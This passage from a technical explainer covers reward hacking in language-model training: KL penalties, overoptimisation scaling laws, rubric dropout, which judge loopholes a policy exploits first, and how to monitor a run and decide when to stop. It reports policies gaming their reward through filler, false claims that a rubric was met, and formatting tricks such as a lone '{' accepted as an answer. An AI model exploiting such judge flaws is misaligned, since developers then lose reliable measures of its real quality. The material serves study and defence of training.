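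The penalty was too small to prevent this. If the starting model cheats 1% of the time, a policy that always cheats, in the same ways as the starting model, has a KL divergence from it of log 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while the reward for passing the test is 1. A much higher β would make the penalty for cheating larger than the reward, but it would also penalize the policy for solving problems that the starting model rarely solves.

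## How far to optimise and how to check the reward during training

A flaw in the reward that affects few of the starting policy's answers can affect almost all of the policy's answers after training. Suppose 2% of the starting policy's condolence letters exploit a flaw that adds 1 to their reward, and all its other letters get the same score. Under the best policy with a KL penalty of weight β, the odds of a letter exploiting the flaw are exp(1 ÷ β) times as high as under the starting policy. The share of letters that exploit it becomes 5% at β = 1, 53% at β = 0.25 and 99.8% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, the value Guo and colleagues used, the share would reach 99.8% even for a flaw worth 0.01, if training continued to the optimum.

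Before that happens, the answers may improve. Gans gives an example with three possible answers. The starting policy gives a good answer (quality 0.9, reward 0.62) and a mediocre one (quality 0.6, reward 0.48) 49% of the time each. The other 2% of the time, it gives a poor answer (quality 0.4), which earns the highest reward, 0.64, because the reward model overrates one of its features. Gans shows that as β approaches zero, the policy ends up always giving the poor answer. Applying the formula to intermediate values of β shows that quality rises before it falls.

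| β | Average reward | Average quality | Share of poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.552 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.82 | 4% |
| 0.03 | 0.620 | 0.86 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.55 | 69% |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once the mediocre answers are almost gone, the reward can rise further only if the poor answer becomes more common. A test on the starting policy's answers would give little warning of this, because reward and quality are positively correlated among those answers.

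A real policy can also start writing new kinds of answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation moves a policy towards answers that the evaluator's training data barely covered. Superficial features can dominate the scores of these answers, so the reward becomes less reliable as training continues.

### Reward up, quality down

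Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of these smaller models and tracked its scores from both the smaller model and the 6-billion-parameter one.

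They used two methods: reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With both, the smaller model's score kept rising while the stand-in's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of KL(policy ‖ starting model), the change in true quality closely followed

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d),

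where the researchers fitted a and b to the results for each reward model. A larger b means that quality turns down sooner.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL of 4, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(a ÷ b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

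Larger reward models had a lower b, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, and their quality peaked at almost the same KL.

In these experiments, true quality at any given KL was about the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping and gave no extra protection. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. KL is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n did.

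Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, such as much longer ones, because random errors in the reward model can't explain it. Suppose the reward is true quality plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and noise accounts for half the variation in reward. Average quality then rises by half a point for each extra point of reward and never falls.

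Collecting new comparisons during training should postpone the fall. If a developer retrains the reward model k times at equal distances, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra gain of b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b are the same for every new reward model, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

Their experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not how well those labels reflect what people need. If raters prefer flattery, a reward model trained on their choices will score flattering answers higher.

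In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. On medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

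To slow the decline, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then adds nothing to the score at steps that leave that criterion out. With half the criteria left out, Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The peaks were about as high as before, and quality still fell afterwards, though on science questions it fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Leaving out criteria reduces the harm from stopping late, but a developer still has to stop training. They ran each setting only once.

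### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one:

gain in quality ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M))).

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL the developer allows, σ is how much quality varies between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

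The formula comes from a selection problem. The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution is about σ × √(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so the most the developer can do with the data is pick the best of those. A policy with a KL of K can do about as well as picking the best of eᴷ answers. The lower of these two limits determines the gain. If K is well below log(pM), the developer wastes some of the data, and if K is well above it, the policy may overoptimise.

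The gain in quality therefore grows very slowly with more data. If p is 1, raising M from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log(pM) from 6.9 to 13.8. The developer can then allow twice the KL, but the gain rises by only 41%.

The theory doesn't give an exact stopping point. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit that uses log(1 + 2pM) and an achievable gain that uses log(p√(2M)). With M = 1,000 comparisons and p = 1, these logarithms are 7.6 and 3.8. The theory also assumes that answers' rewards are independent and normally distributed, and that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. If rewards are independent, comparing two letters gives no information about a third, whereas a real reward model is useful because it can generalise to new letters.

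In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true quality, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The researchers measured the highest quality each smaller model could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. A formula based on √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in this peak. Formulas based on M or √M fitted much worse, but one based on log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model when the comparisons were noisy. The experiments didn't use human preferences or train a policy, so they are better evidence that extra comparisons bring diminishing returns than that a developer should set K to log(pM).

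### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Most judges have several flaws, and testing the judge alone doesn't show which ones will matter. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes an answer that triggers the flaw and the judge rewards that answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a measure called exposure:

answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

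Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If 1% of them contain a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time, the policy receives about 1.5 rewards per step for that pattern. If 0.2% contain a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 95% of the time, the policy receives about 0.5. The policy is rewarded about three times as often for the more common pattern, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the rarer one.

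Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared the policy's answer with a reference, while a verifier hidden from the policy recorded whether the answer was correct. The 14 patterns included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer was right. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge wrongly accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two.

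A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

The policy exploited the judges only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to these problems, so GRPO gave an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easier problems they accepted about 65%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. If this carries over to writing, a developer should check most closely the prompts for which the policy rarely writes a good answer.

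Fixing one flaw may only lead the policy to exploit another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later began exploiting a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted that pattern more often than the first.

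The experiments used a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters and no KL penalty. It produced the patterns naturally only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted the first exploit every time. These results are good evidence for choosing among known flaws, but weaker evidence about larger policies, which may find flaws that nobody has listed.

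### Before the main run

The developer can start by auditing the reward by sampling several thousand answers from the starting policy, having people look for poor ones with high rewards, and grouping these by what caused the high reward. Multiplying how common each group is by how often the reward overrates it roughly ranks which flaws to fix first. For a rubric, deliberately writing flawed answers, as in *RubricArmor*, can reveal gaps that the starting policy's answers don't. For a critic, the sign-off test serves the same purpose.

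An audit can miss a flaw that the policy rarely triggers. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples could still appear in up to 0.075% of answers, or about one answer every five steps at 256 answers per step. The audit of a critic covers only its first version, because the critic changes during training.

A judge may seem more accurate than it is if its developers test it on the examples they used to improve it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a sample of 15 directories. On the full set of 54 software repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time. Developers should therefore keep some of the human labels out of tuning.

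Next, the developer can do a trial run on a task that has a verifier, without using the verifier's results in training, as Bou and colleagues did with multiplication. The trial should use the same policy, type of reward and training settings as the main run. The developer can then compare the reward with the verifier's results to see whether training is stable and whether the planned warning signs appear when accuracy falls. But a critic that learns to recognise correct answers to multiplication problems may still judge letters by their sign-offs. Performance on letters is also unlikely to peak at the same training step as accuracy in the trial.

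### During the run

About every 20 steps, a judge not used in training should grade answers to a fixed set of prompts, alongside the training reward. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as their training judge, which was affordable for occasional checks but not for every answer. The pattern to watch for is one score falling while the other rises, because a constant difference in strictness can't cause that. The size of the gap between the scores means little, since one judge may be stricter.

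But two judges can share a bias, and both will miss any fault the rubric doesn't cover. The independent judge should therefore also compare answers without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did. To check a critic, the developer can train a new one on expert answers kept out of the main run. The new critic may detect differences that the first no longer detects, but it can't detect a fault that the experts share.

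Simple statistics take almost no compute and can be tracked at every step. Useful ones include the average answer length, the share of answers that hit the length limit, how many begin with the same words, and how often all the answers to a prompt get the same reward. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every answer late in training reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a policy that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when the explanation it asked for was missing. By step 600, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts.

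These counts don't show whether a change is good or bad. Letters may get longer because they now include a real memory, and an invented mouse study might not change an abstract's length or variety.

People should also read samples, including the answers with the highest rewards, and compare early answers with late ones. Wang and colleagues point out in their study of planted biases that a single answer may look fluent, and that the shortcut becomes visible only when readers see how the answers have changed. Readers need the relevant facts and enough time to check them, or they may approve of persuasive mistakes. They can also miss rare faults. If 2% of letters have a fault, a reader has a 36% chance of seeing none of the faulty ones in a sample of 50, and a 5% chance in a sample of 150.

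Once readers find a fault, software can search for more cases. *OPD Before RL* used key phrases to find answers that claimed to be correct, then had a judge regrade them using instructions that warned about this shortcut. The judge had to quote the text that supported each mark. A phrase search misses claims worded differently, so people still need to read some of the answers it doesn't flag.

### When to stop

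The developer should decide on a stopping rule before the run, because a rising reward could later seem like a reason to continue. The rule might be to stop when the independent judge's score has fallen at three checks in a row, or when readers prefer the earlier answers, and then go back to the policy saved before the decline. Waiting for several checks avoids stopping because of noise, and the delay does little harm because the developer can return to a saved copy. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, this would have meant returning to a policy from around step 240, although the training judge's score was still rising at step 600.

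*EvalStop* (2026) automates this kind of rule for computing clusters that run many training jobs. It stops a job when the job's results on separate evaluations decline. Even when only 20% of the simulated jobs involved reward hacking, more than 89% of *EvalStop*'s detections were correct. But the training curves were synthetic, with the hacking modelled on Gao and colleagues' results, so the test doesn't show how well the rule works on real runs.

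A stopping rule fails if all the measures miss the same flaw, because none of them will start to fall as the policy gets worse. Choosing the saved policy with the best independent score also optimises for that score to some extent, so part of its lead may come from the judge's errors. To guard against this, the developer can reserve one set of prompts and one group of readers for a final comparison between the chosen policy and the starting one.
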